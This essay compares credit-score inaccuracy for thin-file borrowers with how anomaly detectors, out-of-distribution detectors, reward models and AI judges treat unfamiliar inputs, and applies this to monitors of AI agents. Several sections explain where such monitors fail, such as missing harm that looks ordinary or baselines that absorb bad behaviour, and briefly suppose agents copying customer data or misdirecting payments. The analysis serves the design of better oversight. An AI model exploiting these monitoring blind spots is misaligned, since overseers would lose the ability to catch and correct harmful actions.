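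To separate the two, they trained their own models on about 365,000 mortgage applicants. They trained one set separately for each group and another with both groups weighted equally. The results below are for XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, using 219 variables from the credit files.

| AUC | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial credit score | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
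| One XGBoost model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| A separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| One model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Neither separate models nor reweighting helped much. Separate models are useful when the same file predicts different behaviour in the two groups, but Blattner and Nelson's separate models relied on similar variables in similar ways. Reweighting gives minority applicants more weight in training, but it adds no payment history to their files.

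Differences in the credit files themselves explained more of the accuracy gap. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types by how thick the file was, whether it included a mortgage, and whether it showed a past default. The disadvantaged groups had more of the types that are hard to score, which accounted for 46% of the gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants. About 43% of minority applicants and 30% of others had thin files, broadly defined as fewer than nine accounts ever or less than ten years of history. Thin files are only part of the reason, because scores also predict poorly for people with a serious past default, and 53% of minority applicants had one, compared with 32% of others.

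Most of the remaining gap was among people with no past default. Adding records of payday loans, which the main bureaus often lack, did not narrow it. In the June draft, Blattner and Nelson attribute it to "irreducible error". Minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings, so their defaults may be harder to predict from any past data. Blattner and Nelson have only suggestive evidence for this, but if they are right, part of the uncertainty about these borrowers is aleatoric, and longer files would not remove it.

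*Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) is more hopeful about algorithms. Its machine-learning model predicted default better than a widely used score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it coped better with low-quality data. In the table above, XGBoost also beats the commercial score, by 0.066 for minority applicants and by 0.058 for others. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a better algorithm can make scores more accurate for people with poor files and still leave them much less accurate than everyone else's.

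Blattner and Nelson's figures date from 2021. *Reducing Racial Disparities in Consumer Credit*, a study of anonymous loan applications, cites a 2024 version that was still a working paper. Zhao and Cochran also cite a 2024 version for the same conclusion, that machine learning had little effect on access to credit because it could not overcome the gaps in traditional data.

If the data are the problem, refusing loans may prolong it, because people who cannot borrow do not build the credit record that would make their next score more precise. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", after the economic term for unemployment that becomes entrenched. This is a hypothesis, because their estimates compare groups of applicants and do not show how often a refusal keeps someone's file thin.

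### Adding bank accounts and rent

Lenders can also look for evidence outside the credit file. Zhao and Cochran tested bank account data, which show income, reserves and spending. They built scoring models with and without these data for people who opened a credit account in 2018 or 2019, and checked who defaulted within twelve months. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, both large lenders, supported the work.

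At a cautious cut-off of 3% risk, a conventional model that used only credit bureau data approved 65.2% of the sample. Adding bank data raised the approval rate by 0.5 percentage points, switching to machine learning raised it by 2.5, and doing both raised it by 3.0. The machine-learning models also approved at least 9% fewer of the people who later defaulted. At the looser cut-offs that subprime lenders use, both changes raised approval rates less, and sometimes lowered them, but they still screened out more future defaulters. Approvals rose most for people with recent negative entries on their files. Loans that ended in default fell most consistently among low- and moderate-income people.

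In this sample, the algorithm made more difference than the extra data, but this is weak evidence against Blattner and Nelson because Zhao and Cochran excluded everyone without a credit score, and few of the people left had thin files. Everyone in the sample had also obtained credit, so the study has no outcomes for people lenders turned away. Zhao and Cochran expect bank data to help people with little or no history more, but write that they "cannot say that definitively".

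New firms have a similar problem. According to FinRegLab, banks have increasingly required borrowers to have been in business for a minimum time, similar to the minimum record required of new Windows programs. FinRegLab's *Sharpening the Focus* (2025) used data from online lenders to test whether recent bank statements could supplement the owner's personal credit score. Adding the bank data made predictions of default more accurate in every segment of borrowers.

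The Urban Institute, a think tank, ran a randomized trial of rent reporting with the credit bureau TransUnion, the rent-reporting company Esusu and several affordable housing providers. Tenants who signed up had their on-time payments reported to the bureau either at once or four months later, and researchers compared the two groups. According to GlobeSt's *Rent Reporting Emerges as a Must-Have Amenity for Credit-Conscious Renters* (2025), reporting led to large and statistically significant increases in the chance of having a credit score, and of having one of at least 601, the start of the "near-prime" range. NLIHC, a US coalition for low-income housing, notes that renters with low or no scores are more likely to be under 25, to live in low-income neighbourhoods, or to be Black or Hispanic.

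The project set out to measure debt, access to credit, late rent and evictions as well as credit scores, according to NEFE's *New Pathways for Credit Building*, but the gains that GlobeSt and NLIHC describe are only in scores. Higher scores don't show that tenants got loans or repaid them. The tenants had also volunteered, so the results may not hold for people who would rather not share their rent history.

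Tenants may have good reasons not to opt in to rent reporting. Late rent can hurt a score, and rent debt that a landlord sends to a collection agency can stay on a credit report for up to seven years, according to Payne's article for the personal finance site Moneywise. This is why most US government efforts have favoured "positive-only" reporting, which the Kansas City Fed describes as reporting only on-time payments. That protects tenants who fall behind, but lenders cannot distinguish a missed payment from one that was made but not reported. If most reliable tenants opt in, lenders may start to treat a missing rent record as a bad sign.

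Privacy is a bigger concern with bank data. The files that Zhao and Cochran used listed the date, amount and description of each transaction, sorted into 64 categories such as salary, rent and loan payments. Consumers normally have to agree before a lender sees such data. Someone with a long credit file can refuse and still get a loan, but refusing is harder for someone with a thin file, who may have no other evidence that they can repay.

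Only 13% of consumers have their rent payments reported to credit bureaus, up from 11% a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *TransUnion Says More Rent Payments Being Reported to Credit Reporting Agencies* (2025). In an older report, *Utility, Telecommunications, and Rental Data in Underwriting Credit*, FinRegLab concluded that such data are "not a panacea" but could benefit a considerable number of people.

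### From borrowers to AI agents

Blattner and Nelson's test for modelling bias would work on an AI monitor. If a monitor makes more mistakes about new agents than about established ones, its designers can train a separate model for new agents or give their cases more weight in training. If neither helps, the monitor probably lacks information, and the designers need other evidence about the new agents, such as test results or logs from an earlier job.

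Their method for refused applicants is harder to apply to AI agents. Lenders routinely record missed payments and their dates, but damage by an AI agent can go unnoticed, and when a monitor blocks a request, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. An agent barred from the payroll database may still have a record with other files, much as a refused mortgage applicant may have a car loan, but its behaviour with harmless files may be a poor guide to its behaviour with valuable ones. An agent's record is also less stable than a borrower's, because a software update can change the agent overnight and leave it with a long record of its predecessor's behaviour.

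A lender that is unsure about an applicant can lend a small amount or charge a higher rate, so the applicant may get a worse loan instead of none. Most monitors lack this kind of option. A monitor that can only allow or block must choose one, however uncertain its assessment is.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender who rejects an application has to give the "principal reasons". If a credit score played a part, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to list the main factors that lowered it. Lenders therefore have to work out which inputs led to each refusal, and an applicant can learn that the problem was a short history rather than a bad one. Neither act applies when a company's monitor blocks the company's own agent, so whether anyone discovers that the agent merely lacked a baseline depends on what the monitor's designers chose to log.

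## Do anomaly and out-of-distribution detectors flag what is rare or what is harmful?

Unlike credit-scoring companies, designers of anomaly detectors rarely have past outcomes to learn from. Yuan and Wu (2022) explain in *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* that most detectors learn from unlabelled data, or from data their designers assume to be normal, because known anomalies are so scarce. A few confirmed anomalies can improve a detector significantly, but a company that has just deployed a new kind of AI agent may not have any. Without them, its detector can measure only how unusual a session is, and the company has to hope that unusual sessions are the dangerous ones.

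### How rarity becomes a score

Suppose a monitor describes each agent session with a few numbers, such as how many files the agent opened, how much data it sent out and how long it ran. Each session is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A detector scores each point and flags those with scores above a limit.

One method estimates the density *p*(*x*) of past sessions and scores a session by −log *p*(*x*), so rarer sessions score higher. If sessions fall into distinct types, a type that makes up 1% of past sessions scores 4.6, and one that makes up 0.01% scores 9.2. The score depends only on rarity, so a session that deletes a backup scores the same as an equally rare one that restores a backup.

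A second method compares a session with its neighbours. The best-known version is the local outlier factor (LOF), which *Fair Outlier Detection* (Deepak P and Abraham, 2020) describes in three steps. The detector finds the *k* sessions nearest to the one it is scoring. It then calculates the session's local density, which is one divided by the average distance to those neighbours, after raising very small distances to a minimum to keep the result stable. Finally, it divides the neighbours' average density by the session's own to get a score, where a value near 1 is ordinary. If a session lies 4 units from its neighbours on average, and they lie 1 unit from theirs, the densities are 0.25 and 1, and the score is 4.

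A third method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input *x* into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it from them. The score is the squared error ‖*x* − *G*(*x*)‖², where *G*(*x*) is the rebuilt version. Training reduces the total error over all sessions, so the network gets good at rebuilding common patterns. A pattern that occurs once in ten thousand sessions adds almost nothing to the total, so training does little to improve how the network rebuilds it.

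Out-of-distribution detectors often rely on a classifier's low confidence instead. For example, a classifier that sorts sessions into coding, reporting and customer support gives each class a probability. The detector passes a session whose highest probability is 0.98 and flags one whose three probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

None of these formulas includes harm. The scores help detect harm only if harmful sessions are unusual more often than harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged session is harmful equal the odds before the alert multiplied by the ratio of the detector's flag rate on harmful sessions to its flag rate on harmless ones. A detector will probably flag an intruder who copies a whole database overnight, but it will probably miss an agent that sends a routine payment to the wrong account.

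### When harm is rarer than novelty

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if harm is rare enough. Suppose agents run 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful sessions and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about 92% of its alerts are false. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half the alerts to be correct.

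Now suppose that 10,000 of the sessions are unfamiliar, because the agent or the task is new, but are no more dangerous than the rest. The detector still catches 90% of the harmful sessions, but it flags 5% of the harmless unfamiliar ones.

| Sessions | Harmful | Harmful and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 familiar | 90 | 81 | 899 | 8.3% |
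| 10,000 unfamiliar | 10 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |

Unfamiliar sessions make up a tenth of the traffic but more than a third of the false alarms. A reviewer would need to read about 57 alerts on unfamiliar sessions to find one harmful case, compared with 12 for familiar sessions. Reviewers who notice this might start dismissing alerts about new agents, including the correct ones.

The higher flag rate would be easier to defend if unfamiliar sessions were more dangerous. If one in 200 of them were harmful instead of one in 1,000, alerts about them would be as reliable as alerts about familiar sessions, though harmless newcomers would still be five times as likely as usual to trigger one. The company can't tell from the alerts alone whether unfamiliar sessions are more dangerous. It would also need to check a sample of the sessions that passed.

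### Which groups stand out?

The 5% in this example is invented. Researchers have studied whether detectors flag unfamiliar but harmless cases more often, mostly by looking at small groups of people.

Deepak P and Abraham consider a dataset that is 75% men and 25% women, with a distance measure that treats two people of the same sex as more alike. A man's nearest neighbours are mostly other men, who are close to him. A woman has fewer women near her, so her nearest neighbours include more men, who are further away. LOF therefore gives her a higher score than an equally unusual man. The opposite can happen if designers adjust the distance measure with only the main groups in mind. A very small group can then end up packed so tightly into one corner of the space that LOF flags none of its members.

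Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, tested several detectors in simulations and found that some flagged a group more often when it had less data, while others flagged it less often. They created two groups of 1,000 members with equal shares of true outliers, then randomly deleted members of one group, in some runs as many as 80%. An isolation forest flagged the thinned-out group far more often than the other and with more false positives. This method splits the data at random and gives high scores to points that only a few splits can separate from the rest. An autoencoder showed the same pattern, though less severely. LOF flagged the thinned-out group less often and produced more false positives in the intact group. It compares each point with its neighbours, which were also sparse in the thinned-out group, so the outliers there stood out less.

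The same shortage of data made two detectors too suspicious and a third too lenient, so a company with few new agents can't tell from that alone which way its monitor errs.

In another simulation, Ding and colleagues gave some members of one group features typical of the other, which broke the group into many small clusters. LOF flagged more of these clusters as the change spread, and beyond a certain point it flagged nobody in the other group. New AI agents may be more like this fragmented group than like a small, uniform one, because agents that are equally new may have nothing else in common. Ding and colleagues also note that some groups are naturally more spread out than others, so even perfectly collected data would not remove the problem.

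*Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (Livanos and Davidson, 2024) tested two detectors on 63,233 photographs of faces from two public collections, with a total of 111 tags such as "Gray Hair" and "Wearing Hat". One detector was an autoencoder. The other learned to map normal images close to a central point and flagged those that landed far from it. For each tag, the paper compared how often each detector flagged people with and without that tag. In over 70% of the 222 combinations of tag and detector, the rates differed by a factor of less than 1.2. Fewer than 2% of the groups fared badly every time.

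Large gaps usually depended on both the detector and the dataset. In a collection of celebrity photographs, the autoencoder flagged people with beards more than three times as often as others. The other detector flagged them 1.27 times as often in the same photographs, and in a more varied collection both detectors flagged bearded people about as often as everyone else.

Livanos and Davidson then compared four possible causes: how hard a group's images are to compress, how much irrelevant features such as hats and backgrounds vary, how unreliable the tags are, and how small the group is. All four correlated with unequal flagging, difficulty of compression most strongly and group size most weakly. An autoencoder's score is its compression error, so groups that compress badly will get more flags almost by definition, which makes the first result less informative. The weak correlation with group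 size is more interesting because, as Livanos and Davidson note, earlier work had blamed under-representation for the unequal treatment of men and African Americans in such photographs. If this finding carries over to AI agents, a new agent that does familiar work in a familiar way may rarely be flagged, while an old agent with an unusual job may be flagged often.

### What equal flag rates cost

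Deepak P and Abraham modified LOF to shrink the distances that put small groups at a disadvantage, and tested the result on four datasets. The largest held census records of 48,842 adults, with race, sex, nationality and marital status as the sensitive attributes. On this dataset, the original and modified versions each flagged 500 people. A mild correction kept 472 of the original 500 and reduced the gap between the groups' shares of the flagged list and their shares of the population by 34%. A stronger correction kept 444 and reduced the gap by 40%. Across the four datasets, the gap fell by about 30% on average.

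Replacing 28 of 500 names seems like a small change, but nobody knows whether it made the list better at identifying harm. The datasets have no labels for true outliers, so Deepak P and Abraham could only measure how closely the new list matched the old one. If the old list was mostly false alarms, a close match would not show that the new list is accurate.

*FAIROD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2021) used labelled data and trained an autoencoder to reduce three quantities at once: its reconstruction error, the correlation between people's outlier scores and their group, and any departure from the original detector's ranking within each group. The third is meant to stop the detector from equalising flag rates by flagging people at random. Training uses group membership, but the finished detector doesn't need it.

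On six datasets, four of them real, the detector came close to flagging both groups at the same rate. Its average score on a measure of equal rates was nine times that of an ordinary autoencoder. It ranked true outliers about as accurately as the ordinary autoencoder did, and sometimes slightly better. Shekhar and colleagues attribute the improvement to wrongly flagging fewer members of the minority group. But the outlier labels don't always mark harm. In one dataset, the outliers were people who earned more than $50,000 a year. In another they were people who had fallen behind on credit payments, and in a third they were people who had posted abusive tweets. Those two are closer to what a monitor is meant to catch.

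Equal flag rates had little downside in these tests, but they have a larger one if one group really is more dangerous. Suppose newcomers and incumbents each run 10,000 sessions, 400 of the newcomers' sessions and 200 of the incumbents' are harmful, and reviewers have time to check 600. A perfect detector would send them the 600 harmful sessions. With equal flag rates, it would have to send 300 from each group, so the reviewers would miss 100 harmful sessions by newcomers and check 100 harmless sessions by incumbents.

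A simpler way to get equal rates is to rank each group separately and flag the same share from the top of each list. Shekhar and colleagues reject this because the detector would need access to each person's group when it makes the decision, which is unlawful in some settings. That objection has little force for software, because a company can give its monitor each agent's age and compare new agents with one another if it has enough of them.

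### New content in a familiar form, familiar content in a new one

An input can be unfamiliar because its content is new, which researchers call "semantic shift", or because familiar content appears in a new form, which they call "covariate shift". For example, an agent that has only ever written reports may try to change a firewall setting, which is a semantic shift, or ask for its usual spreadsheet in Portuguese instead of English, which is a covariate shift. A monitor that can't distinguish the two will delay the Portuguese request unnecessarily.

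*COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detectors for images, treats only new content as out-of-distribution. A classifier trained to recognise dogs should also recognise a badly lit dog, so a detector shouldn't flag that picture. But *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested detectors on classifiers trained with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that modern detectors were better at flagging known objects in a new style than at flagging new objects. This was true even when both sets of pictures were about equally far from the training photographs. The tendency seemed weaker in an older method, which checks the classifier's highest probability.

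In one example, three detectors rated a familiar image as more normal than 99% of pictures of unknown objects. After a modest change to the image's appearance, they rated it as more normal than only 84%, 62% and 61%, although the object and the classifier's label for it had not changed.

Confusing a change in form with a change in content also makes benchmark results look better than they are. According to *COOkeD*, "far" test sets, which researchers treat as the easy cases, usually differ from the training data in both content and form, while "near" sets differ only in content. A detector can therefore do well on a far set by responding to the style of the pictures, and designers may conclude that it detects new content.

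Some researchers think a detector should take form into account. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) count a photograph of a skin lesion as out-of-distribution if somebody has drawn on the skin in ink, even if the lesion belongs to a known class, because ink can make the classifier wrong. The ink matters if the alert means "don't rely on this diagnosis", but not if it means "this patient has an unknown disease". The designers of a monitor also need to choose what an alert means, because the monitor may be unreliable on a request in Portuguese even when the request is harmless.

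Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured one drawback of making a system more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on examples from outside its known classes. It improved the detection of new classes in most of their tests, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on known classes that appeared in a changed form, because the classifier had learned to give low confidence to too many inputs.

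### Unfamiliar inputs that pass as ordinary

Besides flagging harmless novelty, detectors also miss a great deal of novelty, some of which may be harmful. Li and colleagues argue that this failure is inherent in the common methods, because a classifier learns only what separates the classes it has seen. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other because some feature of the aeroplane happens to match.

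When a small network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs, its internal features for dogs and cats were nearly identical, because nothing in training had required it to tell them apart. A detector based on those features separated dogs from familiar pictures with an AUC of 0.537, where guessing would score 0.5.

Larger models have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers, setting each detector to accept 95% of familiar images. Detectors based on the classifier's confidence also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images. The researchers also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Over 95% of examples from one unfamiliar dataset passed as familiar, as did over 92% from another.

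The first of those text results is less alarming than it looks, because its dataset, SNLI, involves the same judgement and the same three answers as the training data and differs only in the kinds of sentences. By the definition in *COOkeD*, its examples are familiar content in a new form, so a detector should let them through. The second dataset pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, which is a different task, so the 92% there is stronger evidence of a real failure.

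Low confidence can also come from ambiguity. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and a classifier may split its confidence between two correct labels. Detectors distinguished these familiar pictures from unknown objects poorly, with an AUC of only about 0.6. A monitor with this weakness would flag an ordinary session that is half coding and half reporting, and pass a dangerous one that looks like pure coding.

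More data of the usual kind doesn't necessarily help a detector recognize unusual inputs. Li and colleagues point out that epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from a lack of data, concerns which of the known labels is correct, not whether the input is unfamiliar. Adding familiar examples reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters, which lowers its epistemic uncertainty even for inputs unlike any in its training data. In their experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew. A monitor trained on an enormous log of normal sessions could likewise become more confident about a strange one.

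Density estimates have a different weakness. An estimate *p*(*x*) measures only how likely an input is under the familiar source, but deciding whether the input is unfamiliar also requires knowing how likely it is under some other source. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data centred on 0 and unfamiliar data centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and +2 the same score, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUC works out at about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, rates points as more unfamiliar the further right they lie, and its AUC is about 0.92. The worse model is the better detector here, but a designer would have to know where the unfamiliar data lay to choose it. Even a detector that made the comparison perfectly would identify unfamiliar inputs, whether or not they were harmful.

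Adding a class called "anything else" is not enough either. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A monitor that learned about harm from last year's incidents would probably do best on similar ones.

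Li and colleagues conclude that detecting novelty with an ordinary classifier is "fundamentally flawed", which may be too strong. They accept that training on many more classes generally improves detection. They also estimate that no method could get the error below 5% on a hard test, even with the largest model. But that estimate comes from a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, and a more flexible classifier might have separated them better. Real detectors can't be trained on the unfamiliar examples in advance, though, and the detectors they tested did worse than the linear classifier.

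#### Looking in the wrong place

Anthony and colleagues found a more specific blind spot, one that people also have. In a well-known psychology experiment, people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Later studies showed that people notice an unexpected object more often if it resembles what they are watching for. Anthony and colleagues report a similar pattern in detectors when marks are hard to spot.

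Their main example is a classifier for skin lesions, which are reddish. One common detector had an AUC 31.5% higher for images with red ink than for images with black ink, although black ink looks less like a lesion. Most of the 40 detection methods they tested on seven benchmarks did worse when a mark's colour differed from that of the region the classifier relies on. On the skin images, the AUC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for methods that use the network's internal features and 1.5 points for methods that use its confidence.

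To check that colour was the cause, the researchers digitally recoloured colour charts in some of the photographs, and the drop remained. They also trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and added small squares to the images. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts and retrained the classifier, dark squares became easier to detect.

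The likely explanation is how some detectors measure distance. They divide each deviation by how much the training data normally vary in that direction, so a large deviation adds little to the score where large deviations are common. In these networks, the colour of a mark tends to shift the features in directions that already vary a lot, so even a striking change of colour adds little. Removing five of the most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods.

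These misses matter because some of the marks reduced the classifier's accuracy, purple ink by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9. Large marks were easy to detect in any colour, though, and Anthony and colleagues tested only medical and industrial images, not AI agents. Still, their result contradicts the common assumption that stranger inputs are easier to catch. A monitor that has learned to track file access might miss a new kind of harm that involves no files.

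#### Declining to answer

Some classifiers abstain when their confidence is low and pass the case to a person. This helps only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, which may not be true for cases with little training data. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 familiar cases right and abstains on the 20 it is least sure of, which include 8 of its 10 mistakes. Its accuracy on the remaining 80 is 97.5%. Suppose it also gets 70 of 100 unfamiliar cases right, but its confidence on them is unrelated to whether it is correct. Abstaining on 20 of these removes about 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so its accuracy stays at 70%. The accuracy gap between the two groups grows from 20 points to 27.5, although the classifier abstains equally often in both.

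If the classifier assigned suitably low confidence to unfamiliar cases, it would abstain on many more of them. Newcomers would then wait longer for a human decision but face fewer mistakes. Whether abstention hurts them through delay or error depends on how well the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy on their cases, so an average over all cases won't show which harm they face.

### Baselines for new accounts and agents

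Microsoft's Entra ID Protection also compares human users with their own past activity. According to its documentation, a new user starts in a "learning mode" during which the system turns off its alert for "unfamiliar sign-in properties". This mode lasts at least five days, and longer if the system needs more data on how the person signs in. Another alert, for atypical travel, has a learning period of 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. A user who has been inactive for a long time can go back into learning mode, much as an old credit file can become too stale to score.

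With these two alerts, Microsoft has chosen to be lenient towards newcomers. Honest new employees don't set off an alarm with every first login, but the alerts also miss an intruder who gets into an account in its first days. Other alerts cover part of this gap. For example, a sign-in from an address that Microsoft already knows to be malicious is suspicious without any baseline for the user.

Learning periods designed for employees may not work well for AI agents. An agent that exists for an hour to do one job will never complete a five-day learning period. If the alert stays off during that period, it will never protect the company from that agent. If the alert is on from the start, every resource the agent opens will count as unfamiliar.

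Longer-lived agents have a different problem, because two weeks of data don't cover everything they do. Suppose an agent has 20 tasks that each come up once every 30 days, spread evenly over the month. A 14-day learning period would include about nine of them. The other eleven would look unfamiliar when they first came up, even though they were always part of the job. The monitor can also make the reverse error. If an agent was misconfigured from its first day and copied customer data somewhere it shouldn't, the baseline would include the copying, and the monitor would raise an alert only when someone fixed the configuration and the copying stopped.

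## Do reward models and AI judges mark down unfamiliar answers?

Reward models and AI judges are meant to measure how good an answer is, whereas anomaly detectors are meant to measure how unusual something is. An unusual answer can be good, but in several experiments reward models and AI judges gave higher scores to answers to which a language model assigned higher probability.

Researchers measure how predictable a finished answer is by feeding it to a language model, which assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. They then average the logarithms of these probabilities. If each token has a probability of 50%, the average log-probability is about −0.69, and if each has 25%, it is about −1.39. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, so lower perplexity means more predictable text. The rarity score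 in some anomaly detectors is also a log-probability, but with the sign reversed and no averaging.

A model tends to assign higher log-probability to text when it was trained on a lot of similar text, so log-probability is a rough measure of how much data the model has on an answer. The measure is rough because good answers can also be easier to predict. A model that has learned arithmetic will assign a high probability to "4" as the answer to 2 + 2, and a judge should prefer that answer.

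### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the problem to the people who supply preference data for reward models. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and to think text truer and better when it is easy to process. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected raters to favour conventional answers, a tendency they call "typicality bias". They model the score of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

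*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + *α* · log *π*_ref(*y* | *x*) + *ε*(*x*)

Here *r*_true is the answer's true quality, and *π*_ref is the probability that a base model (a language model before developers train it to be helpful) assigns to the answer. The noise term *ε* depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when raters compare two answers to the same prompt. Only quality matters if *α* is zero, but a positive *α* gives the more typical of two equally good answers a higher score.

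They estimated *α* from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared the helpfulness ratings in 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. A logistic regression on the difference in average log-probability gave a weight of 0.57 with the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with the base model GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's predicted chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as its typicality advantage went from one standard deviation below the mean to one above.

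Matching answers on correctness removes one obvious explanation, but the answers can still differ in clarity or completeness. A clearer answer may be both more helpful and more predictable, so some of the estimated weight may reflect real differences in quality.

Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The base models assigned the preferred answer the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These comparisons are weaker evidence because they don't control for correctness. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets, so the pattern isn't limited to human raters.

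An invented example shows how the bias can reverse a ranking. It applies the weight of 0.57 to the average log-probability per token, as the regression did.

| | Conventional answer | Unusual answer |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Average log-probability | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| Typicality term (0.57 × log-probability) | −0.57 | −1.14 |
| Score | 0.43 | 0.16 |

Reward models usually convert scores into predicted choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that answer A beats answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). The unusual answer would win 57% of comparisons on quality alone, but it wins only 43% with the typicality term included. To win half, it would have to be good enough to win 64% of unbiased comparisons.

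Using the reward model to choose answers makes the effect larger. In the example, 43% of raters still pick the unusual answer. But a reward model that has learned the two scores correctly always ranks the conventional answer first, so a developer who keeps only the top-scoring answer never sees the unusual one, even though it is better. Collecting more ratings doesn't help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias, because the bias is in the preferences.

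### Familiar to which model?

Two language models can assign different probabilities to the same answer. Developers usually build a reward model by adding a scoring component to an existing language model and training it on preferences, so the choice of starting model can affect which answers score well. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom". The paper cites an earlier analysis of ten leading reward models, in which the choice of starting model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked words.

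Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models. They took 4,800 answers from a collection written by 24 models, scored each answer with five reward models, and measured how predictable it was to ten language models. Some text is predictable to every model, so they subtracted the median for the other nine models from each model's figure to measure how much more predictable an answer was to that model than to the rest.

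The correlations with reward were weak on average, at about 0.1 in absolute value. For individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive for some and negative for others. Correlations of that size account for roughly 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers. The reward models therefore scored some familiar styles higher and others lower.

Subtracting the median removes the general typicality that Zhang and colleagues studied, so a small result here doesn't contradict theirs. Fein and colleagues also didn't hold answer quality fixed in this experiment. If the better answers in the collection happened to resemble one model's style, an accurate reward model would produce a positive correlation for that model. Similarly, a negative correlation may arise because the answers in that style were worse.

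### AI judges and their relatives

Researchers noticed early that AI judges tended to favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first posted in 2024) compared eight judges with human verdicts on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

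Wataoka and colleagues suspected that familiarity caused the self-preference. They sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judges and people chose each answer. Four of the six judges they could test this way favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of the judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer. This suggested that self-preference might be a preference for familiar text, which includes a model's own writing. But they could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because they could not obtain its perplexities.

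#### A test across model families

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on four families of openly available models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), each a series of related models from one developer. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, on 194 prompts. No judge graded its own output, so any favouritism had to be towards related models.

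A judge might support its own family's answers because they are better. To rule this out, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen judges gave Qwen's answers a support score of 0.620 (1 means always choosing them), while judges from the other three families gave the same answers 0.544. Yi's answers were weaker, but Yi judges still gave them 0.497, compared with 0.421 from the other families. Judges from all four families scored their own family's answers higher than the other families did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

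Text from a judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for text from other families, so its tokens were typically about twice as probable. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their regression, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. A shared family raised an answer's odds of winning by 35% before the adjustment and by 12% after it, which was still statistically significant.

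The regression does not show that familiarity causes 61% of the favouritism. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the other coefficients even if that variable is not a cause. Something else could also make an answer both more predictable and more appealing. For example, a family's developers may have trained all its models to prefer the same way of structuring an explanation. Awuni and colleagues also measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer.

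Two human annotators judged 400 pairs to check whether people also thought the favoured answers were better. They agreed on 266 pairs, and in the part of this set with complete data, adding their verdicts hardly changed the family coefficient (0.370 before and 0.382 after). But because they disagreed on the other third, their verdicts could have missed smaller differences in quality.

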